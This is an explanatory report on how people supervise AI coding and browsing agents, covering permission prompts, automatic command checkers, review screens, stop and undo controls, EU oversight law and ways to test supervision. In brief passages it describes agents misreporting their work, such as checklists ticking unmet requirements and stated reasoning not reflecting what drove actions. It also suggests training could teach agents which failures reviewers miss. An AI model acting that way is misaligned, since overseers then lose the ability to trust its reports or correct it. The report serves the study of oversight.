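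Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers do a coding exercise in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

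An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only six that the checker missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%. But Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so people may be more careful at work than these figures suggest.

The value of a prompt depends on how carefully the person checks it. In the payment example, a developer who catches every mistake saves an expected $90. Catching 13.6% of mistakes saves about $12, and catching 5% saves $4.50, which is less than the $5.10 it costs to ask. People probably check a $900 bill more carefully than a shell command, but the same reasoning applies to any prompt they see dozens of times a day.

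Reading every prompt also brings little reward. If one in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes 10 seconds to read, the developer spends nearly three hours reading for every dangerous prompt they find. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

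Experienced users also turn off approval prompts more often. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new Claude Code users let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. According to Blockchain News, that share exceeds 40% by the time users have completed 750 sessions, and they go from interrupting the agent in about 5% of turns to 9%. Experienced users seem to approve fewer individual steps but intervene more often when they see a problem.

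By August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with approval prompts switched off. Anthropic then made the automatic checker the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. If the checker blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

People scrutinize plans much more than single commands, and they reject 39% of plans. That rate isn't directly comparable with the rate for single commands, since a developer may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists approving a whole plan as one way to reduce fatigue, and notes that the most common prompts, which show a raw command on one line, give people the least information. One plan with reasons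 is easier to judge than 40 separate commands. The agent should ask again if it needs to do something outside the plan.

### Alarm fatigue

Hospital staff and plant operators have long had the same problem with alarms. A bedside monitor sounds when a patient's heart stops, but also when a sensor slips off a finger. If most alarms don't require treatment, staff learn to respond slowly or turn down the volume, and may miss an emergency. In a control room, one failed pump can set off dozens of alarms as pressure, flow and temperature leave their normal ranges.

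Hospitals can adjust alarm limits for each patient and wait a few seconds before sounding an alarm, in case the reading returns to normal. Control rooms can rank alarms and hide those caused by another fault. The same methods suit software agents. If the shop's test database fails, all five agents may report errors within a minute, but the developer needs only one alert that names the database and the agents it affects.

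Permission prompts carry an extra risk because a developer who clicks "Approve" without reading starts an action, unlike a nurse who ignores an alarm. If the developer ignores the prompt instead, the agent only waits. An interface should therefore never treat silence as consent for an irreversible action.

### Asking fewer and better questions

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) limited how many questions customer-service agents could ask. Each question used one unit of the user's attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and another if it wasn't worth asking. For example, asking a customer to confirm their only order wastes attention, but only the customer can approve a replacement, so that question is worth asking.

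Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. Limits of one to three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 36% to 73%, while the agents kept 86% to 94% of their task scores. Checking each question against the user's earlier answers reduced that demand by another 13%. The users were simulated, though, and a loss of up to 14% in task scores could be too large for work on sales tax. A strict limit could also prevent an agent from asking an important question. The study exempted confirmations that the service's rules required, and the developer should likewise exempt confirmations of large payments and deletions.

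Asking fewer questions isn't always better. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows mathematically that an agent with other useful work may do better to ask early, because it can keep working until the answer arrives. It can also keep looking for the answer itself and withdraw the question if it finds it. In one example, an agent with nothing else to do should search first, while an otherwise identical agent with one piece of work left should ask at once. The chance that the person has to answer is 50% in the first case and 75% in the second. The records agent could follow the same approach by sorting the accounts while it waits for a decision on what to do with them.

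### Which agent to answer first

Suppose the developer returns from a meeting to find four requests, in this order of arrival:

| Request | Time to answer | Agents blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Review the help pages so the help agent can start the next batch | 12 minutes | 1 |
| Archive or delete the old accounts? | 1 minute | 1 |
| Which of two repairs should the search agent make? | 5 minutes | 1 |
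| How should the tax and discount agents round a refund? | 6 minutes | 2 |

Answering everything takes 24 minutes in any order, but the order changes how long the agents wait. To find the total, the developer adds up the minutes until each blocked agent gets its answer, counting the refund question twice:

| Rule | Order | Total waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | Help, records, search, refund | 12 + 13 + 18 + 2 × 24 = 91 minutes |
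| Most agents blocked first | Refund, help, records, search | 2 × 6 + 18 + 19 + 24 = 73 minutes |
| Shortest answer first | Records, search, refund, help | 1 + 6 + 2 × 12 + 24 = 55 minutes |
| Fewest minutes per blocked agent first | Records, refund, search, help | 1 + 2 × 7 + 12 + 24 = 51 minutes |

The last row follows Smith's rule, a scheduling method published in 1956. It divides each job's length by its importance and starts with the job that has the lowest ratio. Importance here is the number of blocked agents, but it can also include urgency. If each minute of waiting for the search repair did five times as much damage as a minute of any other agent's waiting, search would move ahead of the refund question, reducing the weighted total from 99 to 79.

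If new requests keep arriving, Smith's rule could leave the long help review at the bottom all day. The developer could set aside a fixed time for reviews, or the software could raise a request's importance as it ages. The rule also ignores deadlines and the time and effort of switching between projects.

It can also fail when agents may find answers on their own. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an urgent agent has a 75% chance of finding its answer in existing records, and a less urgent agent has a 10% chance. If these are the only two agents, the person should answer the urgent one first. But if there is a third agent that can't find its own answer, the person should first answer the less urgent agent while the urgent one searches, because that search will probably succeed and leave the person free to help the third.

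The reversal lowers the expected cost by only about 4%. Across 864 simulated cases, a method that accounted for how each pair of agents competed for the person's time cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three simple rules for when to ask. These results come from models that assume each search's chance of success is known. For five agents, length and the number of agents blocked are easier to estimate.

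### Exhaustion from supervising agents

Answering agents' questions can tire people even when the questions are well ordered. In a March 2026 survey of 1,488 full-time US workers by the consulting firm BCG, 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced what the researchers called "AI brain fry". Workers who did a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue and were 19% more likely to report information overload. The survey can't show that supervision caused the fatigue, since people who oversee a lot of AI may also have more demanding jobs.

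Jozefiak (2026), in *I Have Unlimited Execution Now. My Attention Ran Out First*, cites the survey and describes a similar experience. He had more than 50 agent threads open on some days, and for months he found the work fast and satisfying. Then he started finishing each week drained by "a hundred teeny tiny decisions a day", even though he left the middle of the work to the agents and mostly tested and approved their results.

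Answering questions in batches would reduce switching between tasks. If each of 20 questions a day breaks the developer's concentration for five minutes, the developer loses 100 minutes. Answering them in four batches would cut that to 20 minutes. With a batch every two hours, a question would wait an hour on average, which does little harm if the agent has other work. Urgent questions would still need to interrupt the developer immediately, and the developer would still have to make all 20 decisions. If the decisions themselves tire the developer, they need to run fewer agents or let the agents decide more.

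## Checking results and correcting agents

By early afternoon the developer has answered every question, and the tax, discount and help agents all report that they're finished. The developer still has to decide whether their work is right. Being good at following agents doesn't make a person good at checking their work. ParallelPilot, for example, didn't make people feel significantly more in control, and Long and colleagues call giving people that feeling the next frontier.

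A supervisor can follow an agent by glancing at its state, but needs to know the task to judge its work. For example, the developer can see that all 40 sample orders are correct without knowing whether any of them includes a refund. A wrong judgement is also harder to notice than a missed question. If the developer overlooks a question, the display shows that the agent is idle, but if they accept a wrong tax rule, the card turns green and the error may go unnoticed until a customer complains.

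### Why attentive people miss mistakes

Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily, leads people to accept output they should have checked or rejected, which is called overreliance. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people fly a simulated aircraft, some with a computer aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed events it didn't flag and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better at monitoring.

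Attention also fades when nothing happens. Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines late in their watches, so the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test. For two hours, people watched a pointer move in small steps around a blank clock face and pressed a key whenever it made a rare double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. This is a particular problem with good agents. If one change in 50 contains a serious mistake, the developer reads 49 sound changes for every one that needs stopping, and even more if the agent is better.

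A person who spots a failure may still not understand it. In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, people made navigation decisions with a simulated expert system until it failed. Those who had left the decisions entirely to the system understood the situation less well and took longer to decide for themselves. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The developer faces it when the tax agent gets stuck after working unwatched for two hours.

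In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers leave operators the tasks they couldn't automate, including emergencies, while automation takes away the daily practice that would prepare operators for them. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had not trained to fly by hand at cruising altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

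### Three tests of a better review screen

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to show an agent's work so that people would find its mistakes. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent browses the web and records its plan, actions, reasons and screenshots in a trace.

The researchers began by watching 12 employees of a large technology company use the existing screen. Each person ran three tasks at once: put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. People could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. Among the attempts that ran to the end, the person and agent together got the wrong result for one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

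The mistakes were small and easy to believe. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the browser showed two. In six aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

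Participants also changed their minds about what counted as correct. Three participants noticed that the aquarium's prices varied by day, and each wanted a different calculation. One participant accepted five of the six relevant recipes as good enough. No checker could have settled these cases in advance, because the participants hadn't yet decided what they wanted.

For the second study, the researchers made three summaries by hand and asked 12 people, eight of them from the first study, to judge finished answers.

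| Summary | What it showed | Right verdict on wrong answers | Right verdict on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | A short explanation with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

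People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows that the agent visited sensible pages in a sensible order, but not that it misread a price on one of them. The specification made people look at the result, and they liked its list of assumptions. But it took the longest, and people used each design on different tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of its lead.

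The controlled study tested a new screen that linked the specification to the full trace. Clicking a requirement opened the step and screenshot that supported it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the original screen and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes for each. The counts in this table are calculated from the study's published percentages and averages.

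| Result | Original screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers that people rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per verdict | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer, from 1 to 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |
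| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People who found an error found it about 15% faster with the new screen, but people overall didn't find more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. In standard deviations, the effect was −0.65 on the time to catch an error, 0.18 on accuracy and 0.85 on confidence in wrong answers that people accepted. With so few participants, the effect on time could range from −1.54 to 0.12, so even the gain in speed isn't certain.

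The change in confidence matters most to someone supervising five agents. With the original screen, people felt less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so their doubt gave them a reason to look again. With the new screen, they felt about equally sure in both cases.

Green ticks may have contributed, because the checklist was based on the agent's own account and so also ticked requirements that the agent wrongly reported as met. Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy between the screens. The developer can still use a list of assumptions, but should check at least one outside the agent's record, for instance by working out the tax on one refund by hand.

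### Watching an agent on a misleading page

Watching an agent live, rather than reviewing its work afterwards, may let a person step in before any harm is done. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using web pages that contain dark patterns. These are designs that manipulate visitors, such as a pre-ticked box that shares personal data, a question with a double negative, or an extra item that appears in the cart.

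The researchers built 16 shopping, video and social media sites, each with one trick. Twenty-two people did eight tasks by themselves and supervised Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, on the other eight.

| Trick | Avoided it alone | Avoided it while supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33% | 80% |
| Confusing questions | 46% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of data | 25% | 50% |
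| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Average of all 16 tricks | 72% | 85% |

Tang and colleagues' figures show that results improved with supervision in ten of the 16 tasks, stayed the same in four and got worse in two, although they write that supervision helped in 14. Each figure is based on only 10 to 12 people, so the worse result for registration could be due to chance.

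Much of the benefit seems to have come from Operator's own caution. In an earlier test without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five, which are the ones in the table. People supervising Operator avoided each of the 11 at least 91% of the time. They avoided the five that Operator left to them only 54% of the time on average, though this was still better than the 33% for people working alone.

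People also noticed less when they supervised an agent. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. One participant said the agent had clicked on a product and "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen people had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Many avoided manipulation only by abandoning the task when the agent did something unexpected. Abandoning a task has little consequence in an experiment, but the developer needs the task done.

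Participants watched recordings, and the study counted letting the video run as approval and skipping it as disagreement. It therefore can't show whether participants could have corrected the agent. It does suggest that an approval screen should list the settings the agent left unchanged as well as the ones it chose. Otherwise, if the search agent asks to pay $900 for a year of faster search, the developer may approve the price without seeing a pre-ticked box for automatic renewal.

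### Whether supervising wears down judgement

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these failures grow with use: "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent produces more than its user can examine, so the user takes shortcuts, such as approving a plan because it reads well. Each shortcut removes a chance to practice weighing evidence or solving the problem unaided, so those skills weaken and the shortcuts become more tempting.

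The argument also covers training, because companies use people's approvals to improve their models, and an approval from a tired person looks the same as one from an alert person. Training can therefore favour work that is easy to approve over work that is right. An agent might learn which failures people rarely notice.

Some steps of this argument have stronger support than others. For decades, automation researchers have documented shortcuts and lapses of attention. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is newer and comes largely from studies of other activities. One early study, for example, found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The training loop is a plausible prediction.

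Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize as they happen. To the objection that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary, they respond that training relies on human ratings, and people tend to rate fluent, agreeable answers highly even when those answers make them less critical. Even if future agents need much less checking, that won't help someone who has to approve agents' work today.

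They also propose remedies. The developer could write down the expected total for a few orders before opening the tax agent's result, so that the agent's answer is less likely to influence the estimate. A company could rotate reviewers, have them do some of the work without AI, and keep them separate from anyone who gains when the work passes. It could also plant known errors, or watch for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance. People may also dislike tools that slow them down for their own good.

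### Sharing the load with tests, samples and other agents

The strongest practical reply is that a person doesn't have to check everything, because tests, samples and automated reviewers can do part of the checking and aren't affected by fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues accept this for properties that need no human judgement. How much checking this saves the developer depends on what each method misses.

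Programmers already rely heavily on tests. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned with it, watched it and reviewed its work afterwards. To save time on review, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

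But a test covers only the cases its author thought of. If none of the 40 sample orders includes a refund, the tax agent can pass all 40 and still get every refund wrong. Dhanorkar and colleagues also point to earlier studies of patches that pass their tests but don't work. When the same agent writes the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can appear in both.

Sampling suits large batches of similar work. Suppose the records agent has archived 412 accounts, eight of them by mistake. If the developer checks 20 at random, they have a 67% chance of finding none of the eight. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they must check 128. A small sample can reveal a common mistake but will usually miss a rare one, however serious. The developer can improve the odds by choosing risky accounts, such as those just past the five-year limit or those with unspent credit. Sampling is little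 use for the order-total file, where a single wrong line can affect every order.

An automated reviewer can read everything, and Anthropic's automatic checker caught far more dangerous commands than the company's paid testers did. The value of using one alongside a person depends on whether the two miss different errors. In the controlled study of Magentic-UI, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with either screen. If an automated reviewer caught 80% and its misses were unrelated to the person's, about 9% of errors would get past both. If the person also missed everything the reviewer missed, 20% would get through, the same as with the reviewer alone.

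A reviewing agent is likely to miss the same problems as the agent it checks if both run on the same model, or if it reads the agent's summary instead of the files. Srinivasan and colleagues found that having agents review each other's work didn't reliably make a team safer. A reviewer running on another company's model, with access to the files and the developer's original instruction, has a better chance of catching problems the agent missed, but it still can't detect that the developer forgot to mention a requirement, such as refunds.

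If these methods settle the routine cases, the developer sees mostly disputed and unusual ones, which is the situation Bainbridge warned about. Reviewing one ordinary change in full each day would keep the developer familiar with the code, but it would take time that the tests were supposed to save.

### Correcting an agent that others depend on

Suppose the tax agent saved version 14 of the order-total file at 10:20. The discount agent built version 15 on it at 11:00, and at 11:30 the help agent described the result on a help page. At noon the developer finds that version 14 gets refunds wrong. The developer has six ways to respond, and each works only if the system has certain features. These requirements follow from the dependencies between the agents' work, not from experiments.

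| Correction | Example | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Which refunds did you test?" | An answer that comes from the record and names the version |
| Redirect | "Refund the tax the customer actually paid." | A list of every agent that was using the old rule |
| Pause | Hold the tax agent while the developer checks the law | A stopping point at which the shared file is complete |
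| Stop one | End the tax agent's task | Control over everything that agent has started |
| Stop all | Halt work on the whole shop | A switch that works without the agents' cooperation |
| Undo | Return to the file as it was before version 14 | Saved versions, and a record of what later work used them |

The mildest way to correct an agent is to ask it a question, but its answer may be misleading. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which an agent's stated reasoning didn't reflect what had driven its actions. It is therefore safer to ask "Which refunds did you test?" than "Why did you do it that way?", because the developer can check the first answer against the test output. The agent should also be able to answer without stopping its task, or every question would delay the agents waiting for its work.

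When people redirect an agent, they often want to change one step and keep the rest. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study asked to return to the step with the mistake, fix it and continue from there. When the agent requested approval, they also wanted to be able to suggest an alternative, not just accept or reject its proposal. Going back requires a saved copy of the agent's state at that step, and the agent then has to redo every later step that relied on the corrected one. Any other agent using the same information needs the correction too. For example, if a refund rule changes, an agent working on discounts needs the new rule, or it will bring the old one back in a later version.

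Pausing one agent can block another. If the tax agent has the sole right to edit the order-total file, pausing it blocks the discount agent, which may then appear to have stalled. The display should show that the discount agent is waiting for a paused agent, and let the developer transfer the right to edit the file. Pausing in the middle of an edit could leave the file unusable, so an agent should finish or discard its edit before it pauses.

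Stopping one agent is harder when an orchestrator manages the team. The orchestrator may treat the stop as a crash and start a replacement with the same faulty instruction. It therefore needs a signal that a person stopped the agent on purpose, and an instruction for handling the unfinished task. The stop must also apply to any helper agents, scheduled jobs and test programs the agent started.

Stopping all agents shouldn't depend on their obeying an order. The system can withdraw their access to files, payments and email, starting with the orchestrator so that it can't assign more work. However, stopping an agent partway through a task can lose data. Suppose the records agent archives each account by copying it to storage and then deleting the original. A halt between those steps leaves a harmless duplicate, but if the agent deletes first, the same halt loses a customer's data. The system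 should therefore finish or undo archiving the current account before it stops the agent. It should immediately cut off an agent that is emailing customers by mistake.

If the developer undoes version 14, they also have to decide what to do with version 15. Returning to version 13 removes both the faulty refunds and the discount agent's work. Keeping version 15 and repairing the refunds saves that work, but the developer has to test the combination again. In either case, the help page may now be wrong. A useful undo button would first show these options and their effects, then pause the affected agents until the developer chooses.

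Some actions have effects that can't be undone, and these are the ones to check before they happen. If the shop has already paid out wrong refunds, restoring the file doesn't bring the money back. The developer has to make up for the mistake with new actions, such as further payments and an apology.

### What EU law requires

European law will require some of these controls for certain uses of AI. The AI Act's *Article 14* covers high-risk systems, which their makers must design so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures must fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

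- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or use a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

At least two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face matched in a crowd, before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

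Article 14 doesn't apply yet. Its obligations were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

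The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of high-risk uses, including sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan. Fixing sales tax and rewriting help pages aren't among them, so Article 14 is unlikely to cover the developer's five agents. It could cover an agent that decides which customers may buy on credit.

Lawyers and researchers disagree about how well the article fits agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls it naive to assume that overseers can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. The shop example supports part of that criticism, since a stop button can be easy to build, but whether it is safe to stop an agent in a given state depends on what every other agent is doing. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) is more hopeful about the law, arguing that if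 reacting to problems isn't effective enough, the requirement of effective oversight obliges makers to design for anticipating problems too. The act also requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

Being aware of automation bias may do little by itself to prevent it. One participant in the Magentic-UI studies knew that they could "shut [their] brain off" when using such systems. Requiring more human approvals does not necessarily improve oversight either. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) warns that sending every action to a human reviewer would satisfy the letter of Article 14 but defeat its purpose. If each of five agents took 60 actions an hour, the reviewer would have 12 seconds to check each one.

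## Testing a supervision interface

Suppose the shop now employs several developers who each run a few agents, and it wants to know whether a new dashboard would help them supervise better than the terminals they use today. Asking whether they like it isn't enough, because people can prefer a display, and notice more with it, without catching more mistakes. The shop needs a test in which it already knows where the mistakes are:

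1. Choose tasks from recent work, including the reviewing and merging.
2. Fix the agents' ability, so that people see equally good work on both interfaces.
3. Vary the number of agents each person supervises.
4. Plant known errors in some of the results.
5. Measure the correct work people complete and the errors they let through, as well as their speed, workload and awareness.
6. Repeat the test after people have used the interface for several weeks.

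### Choosing the tasks and fixing the agents

The tasks should depend on each other as much as real ones do. Of the six tickets Long and colleagues set for each app, two changed the same file, two formed a dependency chain and two were independent. One of the six also needed a product decision. That is a good mix, but the shop should prepare more tasks than anyone can finish, so that fast workers don't run out.

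Every participant should get the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions, because small changes can alter what an agent does. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, which they describe in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. When they added six facts to the materials for one task, the model left a certain fault in its work 4 times in 10, down from 9 in 10, although the person's job stayed the same.

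Participants can correct live agents during a test, but every run is different. Replaying a recorded run shows all participants the same events, though they can't change what happens next. One compromise is to replay the recording up to the planted error and then have a live agent take over.

The shop should also run the agents without a supervisor. If they finish a task correctly by themselves, the shop can't use that task to test whether supervision helps. A few failed runs aren't enough to show that an agent can't do a task alone. An agent that fails all five trial runs could still have a success rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 failures in a row.

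### Planting errors

A tester can plant an error by letting the agent finish its work and then using a program to alter it. Peh and colleagues adopted this method after their model refused all five times they told it to state a falsehood, and sometimes revealed the plan in its explanation. The shop could alter the tax agent's work in the same way, for example by changing the refund rule so that customers get back tax on the full price instead of the discounted one.

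Some of the errors planted in a test should be omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71. Seven errors got past all of them, and all seven were missing information. People may find different errors hard to catch, but they can't count on an automated reviewer to catch omissions.

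The errors should also range from subtle to blatant. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) graded its planted errors this way, and almost every AI reviewer caught more of the blatant ones. A test with only blatant errors would make any interface look good. The shop would learn little about its developers from errors that its automatic tests would catch, so it should run those tests first and keep only the errors they miss.

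Agents will make mistakes beyond the planted ones. If a developer rejects a help page because of one of these, the scoring shouldn't treat the rejection as a false alarm. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which tested an AI checker on research papers, used planted mistakes to measure how many the checker caught, and separately had people examine 316 problems the checker reported to see which were real. The shop needs an expert to examine every rejected result in the same way.

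### Correct work, speed and recovery

The most important measure is how much correct work is completed, meaning results that a person accepted and that an expert or a hidden set of tests later confirmed. But tasks differ in size, so a new checkout and a corrected spelling mistake could count equally. The shop can give each task a value in advance, but these values are a matter of opinion. Experts can also miss errors.

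*Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues, divides the response to a robot's request for help into four parts: delivering the request, noticing it, understanding and planning, and carrying out the plan. Timing them separately shows whether a slow response comes from a badly placed alert or a hard decision. But an agent that hasn't detected its own error makes no request, so the time a supervisor takes to notice the problem has to be measured from when the error appears in the record.

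The average time to notice a problem leaves out people who never notice it. If ten people all notice a stalled agent after four minutes, the average is four minutes. If five notice after one minute and the other five never do, the average is one minute, even though half of them missed the problem. The shop should therefore report how many people noticed within a set limit, such as ten minutes.

To measure recovery, the testers can crash an agent or reveal that an earlier version of a shared file was wrong, then time how long people take to get correct work moving again. Speed alone is misleading here too, since the quickest recovery may be to throw everything away and start again. The testers should also count the good work people lost and any damage they left behind. They can fit only one or two such failures into a session, and after the first one people expect another.

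### Errors caught and false alarms

A developer who rejects everything catches every planted error and gets nothing done. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as signal detection, a method psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. It combines the share of errors a person catches with the share of correct results they wrongly reject. Here are two developers who each review 10 wrong results and 30 correct ones:

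| | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 9 of 10 | 15 of 30 | 1.28 |
| Second developer | 8 of 10 | 3 of 30 | 2.12 |

The last column is:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct results rejected)

Here, z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The first developer catches more errors but is much worse at telling wrong results from correct ones. If a test counted only errors caught, developers could score higher just by calling more results wrong.

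The formula fails if someone catches all the errors or none, because z is then infinite. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction that adds half an error to the number caught and one to the total, so four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. A one-cent mistake and a deleted database also count equally toward sensitivity, so the shop has to report serious errors separately.

### Confidence, workload and awareness

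After each verdict, before they learn the answer, people should state how sure they are. The shop can then check whether they are right about 90% of the time when they claim to be 90% sure. Someone who always answers 75% and is right 75% of the time would pass that check, but the shop couldn't use their ratings to choose which results to recheck. The shop should also check whether people are more confident in their right verdicts than in their wrong ones.

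The usual tool for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and their own performance. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reviewed 550 studies that used or discussed the index, which she helped create. She found no generally useful score at which workload becomes too high. Ratings depend partly on what people did just before, and they don't always follow performance. For example, dull monitoring can feel very demanding.

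The index may also be a poor fit for computer work. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) tested it alongside another workload questionnaire on a typical computer task and found little evidence that the two agreed or that either detected the differences researchers care about. The shop can use the index to look for a large difference between two interfaces, but shouldn't treat a low score as proof that five agents are manageable.

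Testers can measure situation awareness by freezing and hiding the display at an unexpected moment and asking questions. "Which agents are editing the order-total file?" tests perception, "Why is the discount agent waiting?" tests understanding, and "Which help page will be wrong if the refund rule changes?" tests anticipation. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, found that question methods of this kind have the most evidence behind them. But the freeze interrupts the work, and the answers depend on memory, even though a good display can spare people from having to remember these things.

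Better awareness doesn't guarantee better work either. Bakdash and colleagues (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance, so one accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), an analysis of 87 studies, describes the link as moderate. Awareness scores therefore can't replace counting errors, though they can help explain why people missed one.

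### Why counting tasks rewards carelessness

The fastest way to finish a task is to accept the agent's result without reading it, so Peh and colleagues record time but leave it out of the score. A company that judges its developers by how many agents they run or how many tasks they close gives them a reason to stop checking the agents' work.

In June 2025, a software company set out to double the number of merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of its developers. The company reached its target in the tenth month, but the target did not measure review. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

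The work may still have been good. Automated reviews covered about 84% of pull requests by the end, and the share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. He and colleagues see no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but these figures leave out mistakes nobody has found yet. Planted errors would have shown whether the new mix of human and automated review caught as much as the old one.

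### When another agent adds no correct work

The fan-out equation estimates how many agents a person can keep active, but the shop needs to know how many produce correct work. To find out, each person should supervise teams of several sizes, in a random order so that practice doesn't always favour the largest. These invented averages for a two-hour session show what the shop might find:

| Agents | Results accepted | Correct | Wrong | Correct work added by the last agent |
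|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 7.6 | 0.4 | – |
| 3 | 11 | 10.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 13 | 11.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 15 | 11.5 | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 17 | 10.9 | 6.1 | −0.6 |

Six agents produce the most accepted results, but the fifth agent adds almost no correct work and more than doubles the wrong results, and the sixth makes matters worse. If repairing each wrong result cancels half the value of a correct one, four agents are best, with a net value of 10.6 compared with 9.8 for five. A real test would also have to show how uncertain each average is, since a gain of 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

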